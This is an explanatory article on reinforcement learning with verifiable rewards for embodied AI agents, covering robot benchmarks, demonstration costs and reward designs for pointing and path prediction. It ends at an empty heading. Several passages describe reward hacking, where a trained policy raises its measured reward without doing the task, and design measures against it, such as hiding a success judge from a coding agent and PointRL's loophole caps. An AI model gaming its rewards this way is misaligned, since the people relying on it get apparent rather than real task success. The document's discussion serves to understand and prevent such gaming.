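# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for embodied AI agents

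## Background: demonstrations, rewards and automatic checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains AI models by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, a rule or program called a verifier checks each result automatically, and a training algorithm makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. Developers first used the method under this name on language models, mainly for mathematics and programming, where checking an answer takes almost no computation. Since 2025 researchers have also applied it to embodied agents, which are AI systems that perceive and act in a physical or simulated world through a body, such as a robot arm or a character in a game.

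Most models that control robots learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of people performing a task, usually by steering the robot remotely. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes good demonstrations as expensive and difficult to scale. Automatic checks appeal to robotics mainly because they can reduce this expense. If a program can tell whether the robot succeeded, the robot can practise without a person recording every example.

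### A robot arm and a drawer

In one task from *LIBERO* (2023), a benchmark of simulated household tasks for robot arms, an arm at a table with a small cabinet on it receives the instruction "open the middle drawer of the cabinet". *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a robustness benchmark built on *LIBERO*, lists this task first in LIBERO-Goal, a suite of ten tasks.

At every step, the agent receives an observation and responds with an action. The LIBERO tasks in *eRLT* (2026) include opening a drawer. For these tasks, the observation consists of a 256 × 256 pixel image of the scene, a second image from a camera on the wrist, and eight numbers that describe the state of the gripper end of the arm. The action is typically seven numbers, six for a small change in the gripper's position and orientation and one for how far to open or close it. None of these numbers represents a drawer or a handle, so the agent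 has to open the drawer through a long series of small movements.

The policy is the model that turns observations and an instruction into actions. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers build on a network already trained on images and text. Kawaharazuka and colleagues define a VLA as a model that takes in both images and a natural-language instruction and itself produces the control commands. This definition excludes a system that only picks a ready-made skill, such as "open drawer", from a menu. A VLA often computes several actions at a time. In *LaST-R1* (2026), the policy outputs actions for eight steps at once and an attempt at a LIBERO-Goal task may last at most 320 steps, so the policy receives new camera images at most 40 times per attempt.

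A rollout is one complete attempt, from the starting scene until the robot opens the drawer or reaches the step limit. The success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed. One VLA evaluated in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) succeeded in 381 of 500 rollouts across LIBERO-Goal, or 76.2%. It turned on the stove in 92% of attempts but opened the middle drawer in only 52%.

### Four ways to teach the same task

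Copying demonstrations is the usual way to train such a policy. LIBERO comes with 50 demonstrations per task. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the policy until it responds to the images in a recording with roughly the actions that the human operator took. *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) points out that this process includes no feedback from the environment. The training error measures how closely the policy's actions match the operator's, not whether they open the drawer. If the gripper comes down two centimetres to the left of the handle, in a position that no recording contains, the policy has no example of how to recover, and its next action may take it further off course. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) attributes such compounding errors to training on limited data. More data would help, but collecting it takes carefully prepared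 scenes, varied objects and skilled operators.

Reinforcement learning replaces the recording with a number, the reward, and searches for behaviour that increases it. An engineer could write a reward for the drawer by hand: subtract the distance between gripper and handle, then add the distance the drawer has moved. Researchers call this a dense reward because it gives feedback at every step. Standard simulated robot tasks have long used such formulas, built from distances, positions and velocities. But each formula fits only one task. Placing a wine bottle on a rack needs a different one, with different weights to tune, and for some tasks nobody knows what to write. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. They also warned that a rough formula often produces behaviour that scores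 well but doesn't do what the designer intended. With too much weight on closeness to the handle, an arm could collect reward by hovering next to it without opening the drawer.

Their own answer was to ask people. A rater watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network then learns a reward function $\hat r$ that fits the choices, on the assumption that the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

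$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sums of $\hat r$ over the steps of each clip. The robot trains on the network's predictions, so people need to rate only a small part of its experience, less than 1% in these experiments. A comparison took three to five seconds. The 700 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues collected for each simulated robot task therefore come to somewhat under an hour of work. This is cheap for one task, and it works for behaviour that a person can recognise but could not demonstrate or put into a formula; they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip in this way. Someone still has to watch clips for each new task, though, and the network's reward remains an approximation of what the raters wanted.

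An automatic check can score the outcome without a formula for progress or a human rater. Each LIBERO task file defines the goal as a logical condition. In the file for a related task, putting a bowl in the top drawer, the goal includes the condition `Open` for the cabinet's top region; in the running example, the same condition for the middle region is enough. According to *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), LIBERO's success checker tests the goal conditions against the simulator's state after every control step, and the rollout ends in success as soon as they hold. The reward is 1 if this happens within the step limit and 0 otherwise. A person has to write the condition once, but scoring each rollout takes no further human effort.

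### Verifiers, learned reward models, and when the reward arrives

The 0-or-1 reward for the drawer is an outcome reward: it depends only on the result of the rollout. A process reward pays for intermediate progress, such as getting closer to the handle. Li and colleagues write both into one formula for the reward at step $t$:

$$r_t = \alpha\, I_{\text{success}} + (1-\alpha)\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s_t, a_t).$$

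Here $I_{\text{success}}$ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, each $\phi_i$ measures some kind of progress from the current state $s_t$ and action $a_t$, the $w_i$ are weights, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between success and progress. Their experiments use only the outcome, so $\alpha = 1$.

Papers assign different reward values to success and failure, even when they use the same kind of yes-or-no test. For example, *LaST-R1* multiplies the reward for success by five, while *eRLT* gives a reward of −1 for each step that leaves the task unfinished and 0 for the step that completes it, so a faster success earns a higher total reward.

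Whether a reward is verifiable does not depend on when it arrives. A verifier applies a fixed rule to facts, such as the recorded position of a drawer. A learned reward model is a trained network that estimates success or progress, usually from video. It can give an outcome reward or a process reward. *VLA-RL* (2025), for example, trains a robot policy with a learned model of progress. Learned models can misjudge an attempt that goes wrong late. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares several of them on a rollout in which a robot grasps a bowl, lifts it towards a plate and then tips it over. The paper's own model lowered its estimate once the placement became unstable, but another, Robometer, kept giving high scores after the attempt had gone wrong. A rule that reads the bowl's final position from a simulator would return 0 for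 this rollout without having to estimate success.

A rule can misstate what people want, but its only errors are those its author wrote into it, while a network may err on any video unlike those it learned from. During long training, a policy tends to find such errors and raise its measured reward without doing the intended task, which is known as reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason for not using neural reward models when training on reasoning tasks.

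### The training objective

*Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term RLVR, gives the objective that the training tries to maximise. In slightly tidied notation it is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,v(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big].$$

- $x$ is the task. For a language model it is the written question, and for the robot it is the instruction together with the starting scene.
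- $y$ is one attempt: a written answer, or a rollout.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. The notation $y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ means that the attempt is a random sample of what the policy does on task $x$.
- $v(x,y)$ is the verifier's result, a fixed positive number for a correct attempt and 0 for any other. With a value of 1 for success, the average $\mathbb{E}[v]$ is simply the success rate.
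- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model as it was before this training began.
- $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy. It is 0 when the two are identical.
- $\beta$ sets the price of moving away.

In a hypothetical example, a policy opens the drawer 52% of the time before training. Its objective is 0.52, because its divergence from the starting policy is zero. If training raises its success rate to 90% at a divergence of 2, the objective rises to 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 with $\beta = 0.05$. With $\beta = 0.3$, it falls to 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, even though the policy opens the drawer more often.

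The penalty comes from training on human preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that without it a policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the weaknesses of an imperfect reward model. A sound verifier removes part of that risk, but perhaps not all. *Tulu 3* reports that language models which moved further from the reference typically scored lower on average across a wide set of tests. The case for the penalty looks weaker for robots. When Li and colleagues dropped it on LIBERO's suite of long tasks, performance rose slightly and training stayed stable. Training also took about 10% less time because the reference policy no longer had to run alongside the new one. This result covers one policy on one suite, and a robot expected to keep many other skills might still need the penalty.

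### An old reward with a new name

*Tulu 3* is a published recipe for the later stages of training a language model. Its RLVR stage kept the objective from preference training but replaced the learned reward model with a verification function. Simple verifiers compared the final number in an answer to a school mathematics problem with the known solution, or tested whether a text followed a checkable instruction. The smaller model's score on the school problems rose modestly, from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the larger model's score stayed at 93.5%.

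DeepSeek-R1 made the approach famous in 2025. Guo and colleagues took a pretrained language model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded it only for correct answers in the required format. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. The share of problems the model solved on a single try rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition for strong school students. Li and colleagues cite this result as their inspiration and ask whether rewarding outcomes alone could also improve how a robot acts step by step.

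Robotics already had this kind of reward. For many years, researchers had given simulated robots a 1 for reaching a goal and a 0 otherwise, which they called sparse rewards, and *Tulu 3* describes its principle as common in the reinforcement learning literature. The old difficulty was that a robot starting from random movements almost never completes a task such as opening a drawer, so it gets almost no rewards to learn from. A pretrained VLA that already succeeds occasionally is a much better starting point. The terminology is not yet settled. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) refers to sparse binary rewards and *LaST-R1* to a "strict verifier", which mean much the same thing. Some definitions, such as the one in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), cover only language models,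 while the one in Kyars's online reference book, *What is RLVR?*, includes environments in which agents act.

### Why a drawer is harder to check than a sum

For mathematics problems with a definite result, Guo and colleagues had the model put its final answer in a marked box, and a rule compared the contents with the correct answer. The text contained everything the rule needed. An embodied agent, by contrast, observes only part of the state of the world. *PF-RL* (2026) formalizes this as a partially observable decision process, in which the success reward is a function of the true state and the instruction, while the policy works from sensor observations. In a simulator, partial observation barely affects the check, because the program stores the exact position of a drawer even when the arm blocks the camera's view. In a real kitchen no such variable exists, so someone has to attach a sensor,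 interpret a camera image or go and look.

Actions also have lasting effects. A language model can write a wrong line, correct it in the next, and still pass a check of its final answer. If a robot arm knocks a bowl off the table while reaching for a drawer handle, it changes the scene for every later action, but a check that tests only the drawer will still return 1. The drawer must also be shut before the next attempt. A simulator can reset the scene on command, and LIBERO stores 50 starting states for each task. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) notes that on physical robots, resetting the scene after each trial takes substantial time and resources, and exploratory movements can damage the robot or its surroundings.

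The time each attempt takes is another obstacle. In the first DeepSeek-R1 experiment, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions per training step, for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. At half a minute per attempt, a single robot arm would need five years to make as many, not counting time to reset the scene. Simulators can run many copies of a scene in parallel, but they still have to compute the physics and render new images throughout every rollout. However, the robot rollouts in *VLA-RL* grew shorter during training as the policy learned more direct movements, whereas DeepSeek-R1's answers grew longer.

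## What human work a verifiable reward replaces, and what work remains

The general case for outcome checks starts with the work of collecting demonstrations, which people have to record for each new task. A policy that copies demonstrations also inherits their limits, and its small errors can build up until it fails. A person writes a check once, and a computer can then apply it to any number of attempts. If these premises hold, human effort goes further in writing checks than in steering robots. Li and colleagues make a similar argument, presenting a 0-or-1 reward as a way around both scarce demonstrations and task-by-task reward design. Each premise is partly true, but the one about the work of collecting demonstrations is weaker in late 2026 than it was two years earlier.

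### What demonstrations cost

*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the best-documented collection efforts. Over 12 months, 50 people at 13 institutions steered 18 identical robot arms and recorded 350 hours of successful episodes, an average of seven hours per person. Much of the work took place outside the recordings. For each new scene, a collector moved the robot, positioned and calibrated the cameras, and listed the possible tasks. Collectors then typically recorded at most 100 episodes in that scene, or about 20 minutes of data. They also marked every episode as a success or a failure (about 16,000 failed), and crowd workers later wrote up to three instructions for each.

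Later datasets are larger. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) released ABC-130K, which they call the largest open dataset of remotely steered robots. For *FineART* (2026), one team labeled the recordings and another audited the labels. The table also includes AgiBot World, with figures from *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026), and the older RT-1, whose collection time comes from *GELLO* (2023).

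| Dataset | Episodes | Hours | Tasks | Reported effort or equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (2022) | 130,000 | – | – | A team of researchers, 17 months |
| DROID (2024) | 76,000 | 350 | 86 | 50 collectors, 18 robots, 12 months |
| AgiBot World (2025) | Over 1 million | 2,976 | 217 | 100 robots |
| FineART (2026) | 40,543 | 1,718 | 151 | Operators, annotators and auditors |
| ABC-130K (2026) | 134,806 | 3,553 | 195 | Two-armed stations at $8,000 each |

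*PyRUA-DataFarm* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of such data. The team's operators needed 36 to 65 seconds, including resets and pauses, to produce an episode of 11 to 28 seconds. Assuming a wage of $40 an hour, a quarter of episodes discarded and a 45% surcharge for supervision and review, the paper estimates labour at about $290 per usable hour in North America, with a range of $190 to $520. A Chinese supplier quoted the team $117 per hour for the full service. At those two prices, the 3,553 hours of ABC-130K would cost roughly $1 million or $416,000.

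These figures are rough. Zhang and colleagues, who are proposing a cheaper alternative, prepared the American estimate with a language model. *SUN* (2026) assumes only $7.25 per hour of human operation. Whatever the wage, much of the paid time produces no usable recording. In the cost model of *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), steering the robot takes two people and yields about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour.

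Each new difficult task clearly requires more human work. The robot in *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026) learned its one job from 250 demonstrations, nearly seven hours of recordings in which people also labelled individual frames. But broad pretraining can reduce this work for tasks close to those a model has already learned. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) report in *EgoScale* up to 88% success at folding a shirt after a single robot demonstration, with a model already trained on other folding. The company Generalist AI says that its GEN-1.5 model can pick up a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration. A demonstration that short can show a robot which task to do but can hardly teach it how to grasp, so the human work has partly moved into pretraining.

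A demonstration may not need a human operator at all. In the system built by Zhang and colleagues, a coding agent receives one short recording of a real scene. It rebuilds the scene in a simulator and writes a program that performs the task, along with a success judge. A video model then makes the simulated recordings look real. If setting up a task costs $F$, each further episode costs $m$, and a human demonstration costs $c$, the automated route becomes cheaper after roughly

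$$N = \frac{F}{c-m}$$

episodes. With their averages of $F = \$26$, $m = \$0.80$ and $c = \$2.86$ for North America, that is about 13 episodes. At the Chinese price of $1.16 per episode it is about 72. Policies trained on 100 generated episodes per task succeeded in 93 of 100 trials on a real robot, against 84 for policies trained on as many human demonstrations.

This result weakens the claim that demonstrations must take a lot of human work, although it covers only five tasks on one type of robot. Checks remain just as useful, because the system relies on the success judge to decide which simulated episodes to keep. An agent that can write such a judge to filter demonstrations could also write one for reinforcement learning, so both approaches may well come to need less human work.

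### How copying errors compound

A copying policy learns only from situations that its demonstrators encountered. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out the consequences in 2010. Suppose a policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations found in demonstrations, and an attempt consists of $T$ decisions. If each decision costs between 0 and 1, the expected total cost $J$ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2,$$

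where $\hat\pi$ is the copying policy and $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator. One might have expected the extra cost to be $\varepsilon T$, the error rate times the number of decisions. The square appears because one mistake can take the robot into a situation that no demonstration covers, where it may keep making mistakes until the attempt ends.

An attempt at the drawer task takes 40 decisions. If a policy has a 1% chance of a mistake at each decision and recovers at once from every mistake, it makes 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 wrong decisions per attempt on average. If it has the same 1% chance until its first mistake but never recovers, every later decision is also wrong. It then gets through 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, of attempts without a mistake, but averages about 7 wrong decisions per attempt. If the task takes 80 decisions, the policy that recovers averages 0.8 wrong decisions, while the one that never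 recovers averages about 25 and gets through only 45% of attempts without a mistake.

The formula is an upper limit. A policy whose demonstrations include some recoveries can do much better, and people can add recoveries on purpose. In DAgger, which Ross and Bagnell published with Geoffrey Gordon in 2011, a person supplies the right actions for the situations the policy reaches when it acts. Allshire and colleagues used a version of it to teach a robot to fold a cardboard box. Their pretrained policy never succeeded. Operators had been folding boxes in different ways, which made the recordings hard to copy, so the team collected ten more hours under a stricter procedure, which raised performance to only 24%. The policy seemed to have learned the overall task but struggled with small corrections. The team then let it run and took over whenever it got stuck, in rounds of 1 to 1.5 hours. Human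 takeovers made up about 30% of the data in the first round and 15% in the second, and Allshire and colleagues call this data crucial to good performance.

The compounding-error result supports training a policy on its own attempts, regardless of where the feedback comes from. A human correction carries more information than a 0 or 1 because it shows what to do next, but an automatic check can score attempts without a person standing by. The check also accepts any method that reaches the goal, including ones the demonstrators never used, while training a policy to copy demonstrations doesn't reward it for finding those methods.

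### One check, many attempts

Checking one more attempt takes almost no work, but someone or something has to produce the attempt and prepare the scene. The premise therefore fits simulation much better than physical robots. In *LocoManiLab* (2026), a testbed for humanoid robots, for example, simulated recordings end automatically when the robot meets predefined success conditions, but on the physical robot the operator decides when the task is complete.

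Building simulated scenes also takes work. World Labs, which has a commercial interest in the problem, writes in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) that preparing robots for a new task or environment can take substantial manual effort. It hopes to reduce that effort by turning one physical task into many simulated ones. Coding agents already do part of this work. Zhang and colleagues tested six combinations of language models and agent software, and the average cost of going from a recording of the scene to five accepted simulated episodes ranged from $12 to $124 per task.

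People still have to verify that the automated checks work. In the cheapest of those six runs, an automated review accepted five episodes of a robot beating a drum. The researchers later found that four of them exceeded the robot's joint speed limit, which the review had not tested. Zhang and colleagues also hide the success judge from the agent that writes the robot's controller, to prevent reward hacking.

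Unlimited scoring is also of little use to a policy that always fails, so most projects still begin with some demonstrations.

### A ledger of human work

The table compares RLVR with the methods it would replace: copying demonstrations, training on labelled answers, and reinforcement learning with human ratings or hand-written progress formulas.

| Human work | Effect of RLVR | What remains |
|---|---|---|
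| Demonstrations | Reduces | Usually a starting set, so that the policy sometimes succeeds |
| Image labels | Reduces | Labels that serve as the answer key; none if the check reads a simulator's state |
| Written reasoning traces | Removes | The model writes its own reasoning, and the reward depends on the answer |
| Preference ratings | Removes | None for scoring attempts |
| Reward design | Reduces | A success condition in place of a weighted formula, unless designers add partial credit |
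| Task writing | Adds | Instructions, scenes and many starting positions that a program can load |
| Success checks | Adds | Writing, testing and repairing a rule for each type of task |
| Scene resets | Removes in simulation; adds on physical robots | Someone or something must restore the scene after each practice attempt |
| Supervision of live robots | Removes in simulation; adds on physical robots | Stopping unsafe movements and fixing hardware during long training runs |

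Some entries depend on how a project defines its reward. For example, *ManipLVM-R1* (Song, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses no reasoning traces or preference ratings, but its rewards still compare the model's answers with labelled boxes and paths. Its reward for a predicted path also combines several distance measures, so people still have a good deal of reward design to do.

Projects that only copy demonstrations can do without a program that recognises success, but they often have people judge it instead, so writing the program is not purely added work. DROID's collectors, for example, marked the outcome of more than 90,000 episodes one at a time. A rule replaces those individual decisions with a single harder one, and any error in the rule applies to every attempt.

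A verifiable reward therefore saves the most work when many attempts share one check in an existing simulator. A team that wants a physical robot to do a hundred unrelated chores, each a few times, might spend more effort on checks and resets than it saves on demonstrations.

### Vedder's forecast and the case for more data

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (2026), Kyle Vedder predicts that robot learning will repeat the history of language models. Developers first trained those models to imitate more and more web text. They then paid people to write better examples, until managing the writers and checking their work became the bottleneck. Since 2024 they have added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and Vedder says most training compute now goes to this step.

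Vedder explains the change by pointing to two faults of imitation learning. A model trained to predict the next word scores better by guessing confidently than by admitting ignorance, and because it learns only by observation, it can mistake a correlation for a cause. Scoring the final result penalizes both faults. In Vedder's view, robot models are still at the imitation stage and are similarly unreliable, and people cannot sit beside a robot and correct it for every new task. Vedder is highly confident that the solution will be to rebuild real scenes in conventional physics simulators, train policies there with reinforcement learning, and deploy them in the real world.

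The analogy works well for reliability but less well for transfer. A language model practises mathematics on the same kind of text it will handle in use, but a robot trained in simulation must then cope with real friction, lighting and soft materials, which the simulator gets slightly wrong. Vedder also concedes that robotics has no equivalent of the web to supply data for its first stage of training.

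Other groups, arguing independently of Vedder, take the opposing view that this first stage can go much further. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes training on 270,000 hours of real manipulation, 76 times as much as ABC-130K, under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Its successor, GEN-1, used half a million hours, according to The Robot Report. Remix Reality's *GEN-1 Foundation Model Boosts Robot Reliability and Speed* (2026) reports success rates of up to 99% on some tasks, with about one hour of robot data for each. This is the strongest evidence for the data-first view, but it doesn't show that demonstrations are enough, because the same article lists reinforcement learning among GEN-1's ingredients.

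Cheaper equipment makes such volumes plausible. The blog post *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* argues that researchers were never going to collect much data with heavy $30,000 arms, but that cheaper, portable devices made it possible. Xiaomi (2026) trained a robot model on 100,000 hours of recordings made without a robot, then on a smaller set that included 7,200 hours from its own robots. Xiaomi reports that prediction error fell steadily as data and model size grew.

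Video of people at work is even cheaper. Ma and colleagues pretrained the same model on either human video or robot recordings, using up to 5,000 hours of each. Pretraining on human video led to lower errors in predicting robot actions, especially on unfamiliar tasks. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) extended the comparison to success rates in simulation, which were higher with human video at every amount from 500 to 5,000 hours. Ma and colleagues still trained each model on 1,500 robot demonstrations afterwards, so neither result makes robot data unnecessary. Zheng and colleagues, who used 20,854 hours of human video, say that it makes robot data more valuable and does not replace it.

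The two sides disagree more about how to make a capable policy reliable than about pretraining, which Vedder also wants. Recent progress has not settled the question. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from the robot-evaluation company Playground, ranks two general-purpose language models above every dedicated robot model. Across five benchmarks, the leading policy now succeeds at least 80% of the time on 43% of tasks, up from 25% of tasks three months earlier. More than half of the tasks still fall below 80%, which is itself a success rate few households would accept from an appliance. Allshire and colleagues, who have as much at stake in demonstrations as any academic group, list applying reinforcement learning to their own models among the open problems they most want others to work on.

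## Checks that compare an answer with labelled data

The simplest check for an embodied agent uses a rule to compare its answer with one stored in a dataset, so it needs no simulator or robot. A vision-language model takes an image and an instruction and outputs where to grip an object, which path to follow or which steps to take. Carrying out the answer would require a separate controller, which plays no part in training. Each attempt is only a short text, so it takes about as little computation as an attempt in mathematics. However, every training question needs a stored answer, and the reward measures agreement with that answer, which is not quite the same as whether the action would work.

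Song and colleagues presented one example, ManipLVM-R1, at the AAAI conference in 2026. They trained two models separately, both starting from the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model from Alibaba. One draws a box around the part of an object that the robot should touch, such as the handle of a knife. The other predicts the path of the movement as a series of points in the image.

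### Scoring a box and a path

Both models receive a format reward of 1 if they put their reasoning and their answer between the required markers, and 0 otherwise. The markers let a program find the coordinates, but the format reward does not test whether the reasoning makes sense.

The rest of the reward for a box is its intersection over union (IoU) with the labelled box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

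$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of union}}.$$

Suppose the label is a 100 by 100 pixel box and the model draws a box of the same size 50 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 50 × 100 = 5,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 5,000 = 15,000 pixels, so the IoU is 1/3 and the total reward, with the format point, is 1.33. If the model's box were also 50 pixels too low, the shared area would halve and the IoU would fall to 1/7.

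Dividing by the union prevents a model from scoring well by drawing a box much larger than the object. A box around an entire image of 640 by 480 pixels contains the handle, but its IoU is only about 0.03. But any box that misses the label completely scores 0, whether it misses by one pixel or by 400, so if all of a model's guesses miss, their scores don't show which was closest.

For a path, the format reward also requires between 3 and 10 points. Three measures then compare the predicted path with the labelled one:

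- The discrete Fréchet distance compares the paths in order. If two people walked along them without turning back, joined by a leash, it would be the shortest leash that let both finish.
- The Hausdorff distance looks at how far each point on one path is from the nearest point on the other, and keeps the largest of these gaps.
- The root mean square error (RMSE) averages the gaps between corresponding points, after squaring them so that large gaps count for more.

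Song and colleagues convert each distance into a score between 0 and 1 and add a reward for ending in the right place:

$$R_{\text{path}} = R_{\text{Fréchet}} + R_{\text{Hausdorff}} + R_{\text{RMSE}}, \qquad R_{\text{end}} = e^{-k\,\lVert \hat p_N - p^*_M \rVert}.$$

Here $\hat p_N$ is the last predicted point, $p^*_M$ is the last labelled point, and $k$ sets how quickly the reward falls as the distance between them grows. With a hypothetical $k$ of 0.05 per pixel, the reward is 1 if the two points coincide, 0.37 if they are 20 pixels apart, and less than 0.01 if they are 100 pixels apart.

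The three distances detect different mistakes. If the labelled path runs through (0, 0), (100, 0) and (200, 0), and the model predicts the same three points in reverse, the Hausdorff distance is 0 because both paths visit the same places, but the Fréchet distance is 200 pixels and the RMSE is about 163. The path scores can total 3 and the endpoint score can reach only 1, so the route counts for more than the arrival. The paper's reason is that a robot needs a safe route as well as the right destination. But the reward measures closeness to a single labelled route, so if the label passes to the left of a cup, an equally safe route to the right scores lower.

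### What ManipLVM-R1 improved

The training data came from ShareRobot, which includes about 6,500 images with labelled regions and 6,800 with labelled paths. The reinforcement learning runs used half the data, while the supervised baselines used all of it. The table compares models from the same family. "Familiar" means held-out ShareRobot data. The unfamiliar regions come from 1,200 images of tools, and the unfamiliar paths come from 500 examples whose labels the researchers checked by hand. Path error is the average of the three distances, in pixels.

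| Test | Untrained 3B | SFT 3B, all data | RLVR 3B, half the data | Untrained 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar regions: mean IoU (%) | 6.15 | 12.69 | 31.0 | 7.40 |
| Familiar regions: success | 0% | 3% | 21% | 0% |
| Familiar paths: error | 175.37 | 126.77 | 110.87 | 107.86 |
| Familiar paths: success | 12% | 20% | 28% | 27% |
| Unfamiliar regions: success | 14% | 4% | 24% | 17% |
| Unfamiliar paths: error | 185.84 | 179.45 | 131.99 | 164.14 |
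| Unfamiliar paths: success | 11% | 14% | 24% | 12% |

RLVR beat SFT on every row with half as many labels, and its advantage was largest for regions. For familiar paths, an untrained model about ten times the size had a slightly lower error, so scale alone may provide some of what the training taught the small model.

The result for unfamiliar regions is harder to interpret. SFT left the model far worse at finding the useful part of a tool than it had been before training. The usual explanation is that the model may have learned patterns specific to ShareRobot's labels and lost more general skills. SFT may also have been poorly tuned, in which case RLVR's advantage over it is weaker evidence for RLVR. Compared with the untrained model, RLVR helped mostly with grasping, where mean IoU rose from 22.48% to 34.65%. For the parts of tools used for cutting, pounding and scooping, it rose by only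 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points.

Success in this table is measured on images, and no robot had to grip anything. A box succeeds if its IoU with the label exceeds 50%, and a path succeeds if it ends within 20 pixels of the labelled endpoint. Even on this measure, the trained models failed on more than 70% of the familiar examples.

Song and colleagues say that their method removes the dependence on costly annotations, but this is true only of written reasoning traces. Using half of ShareRobot still requires roughly 3,250 labelled regions and 3,400 labelled paths.

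### When many answers are right

An instruction to put a cup in an empty part of the table has thousands of correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce one point, which penalises all the others. *Embodied-R1* (Yuan, Cui et al., 2025) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to point at objects, handles and free space, and to trace paths. To avoid penalising correct answers, the dataset stores a region for most of these tasks, and any point inside it is correct.

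For placing objects, the reward is

$$R = 0.1\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.7\,r_{\text{inside}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{distance}}.$$

The first two terms are 0 or 1. The third is 1 near the centre of the region and falls linearly to 0 at a set distance. A correctly formatted point anywhere inside the region therefore earns at least 0.8, and a point just outside it earns at most 0.3. Unlike IoU, the distance term gives some guidance to a model that keeps missing the region.

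Most of the roughly 200,000 examples reuse existing data. To make the placement questions, a program went through about a million robot recordings, found where the moved object ended up in the last frame, and marked that place on the first frame. About 33,000 examples passed the filters. Another 40,000 came from an existing dataset of tool parts, for which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote questions such as which part of a knife to hold. For paths, several vision models picked out the object and tracked it through the video. These models made errors, so the team tuned its filters against a hand-annotated test set.

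This pipeline needs little new labelling, but it only partly solves the problem of tasks with several correct answers. A placement region marks where the object went in one recording. Another free spot on the same table might suit the instruction just as well and still count as wrong. Each path also has only one reference, as in ManipLVM-R1.

Unlike Song and colleagues, the Embodied-R1 team tested its model with a controller that turned the points into movements. The model succeeded in 56.2% of attempts in the SIMPLEREnv simulator and 87.5% across eight tasks on a real arm, without further training on those tasks. This is good evidence that learning to match labelled images can help a robot act, although the success rates also depend on the controller.

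A single region is not enough when an instruction has several targets. In one image with 13 roofs, the instruction is to point to all of them. A rule that only tests whether each point lies on a roof would give full marks for a single point, or for 13 points on the same roof. Su, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PointRL*, designed a reward to close such loopholes. It keeps existing boxes, masks (pixel-by-pixel outlines of objects) and object labels hidden from the model, and pairs each predicted point with at most one target. It also multiplies part of the score by a count term,

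$$S_{\text{count}} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{3.0 \times \text{missing} + 1.2 \times \text{extra}}{\text{number of targets}}\right).$$

With 13 roofs, this term falls to 0.50 if the answer has three points too few and to 0.76 if it has three too many. Points within 5 pixels of each other count as duplicates and lower the score further.

The reward also gives partial credit for near misses, which a model could exploit. A point 10 pixels outside an object's outline would earn 0.97 for location, almost as much as a hit, so the reward caps such points at 0.70. Some instructions refer to a point already marked in the image, such as "the face of the person that the current point is on". A model could collect partial credit on these by answering with a point close to the mark, so the reward limits its main score to 0.25 if it does this and misses the target.

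With only 1,647 training examples, the method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a pointing test called PointArena from 56.11% to 65.58%, and a 2-billion-parameter model's from 25.25% to 56.82%. When Su and colleagues rewarded the larger model for location alone, it reached 60.18%, so the rules about counting, duplicates and copying seem to matter. However, they trained each version only once and do not claim statistical significance. One extra term lowered accuracy. When they took a simpler version of the reward and added a small bonus for moving from the marked point towards the target, accuracy on instructions of this kind fell from 49.5% to 41.0%.

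### Multiple-choice questions from demonstrations

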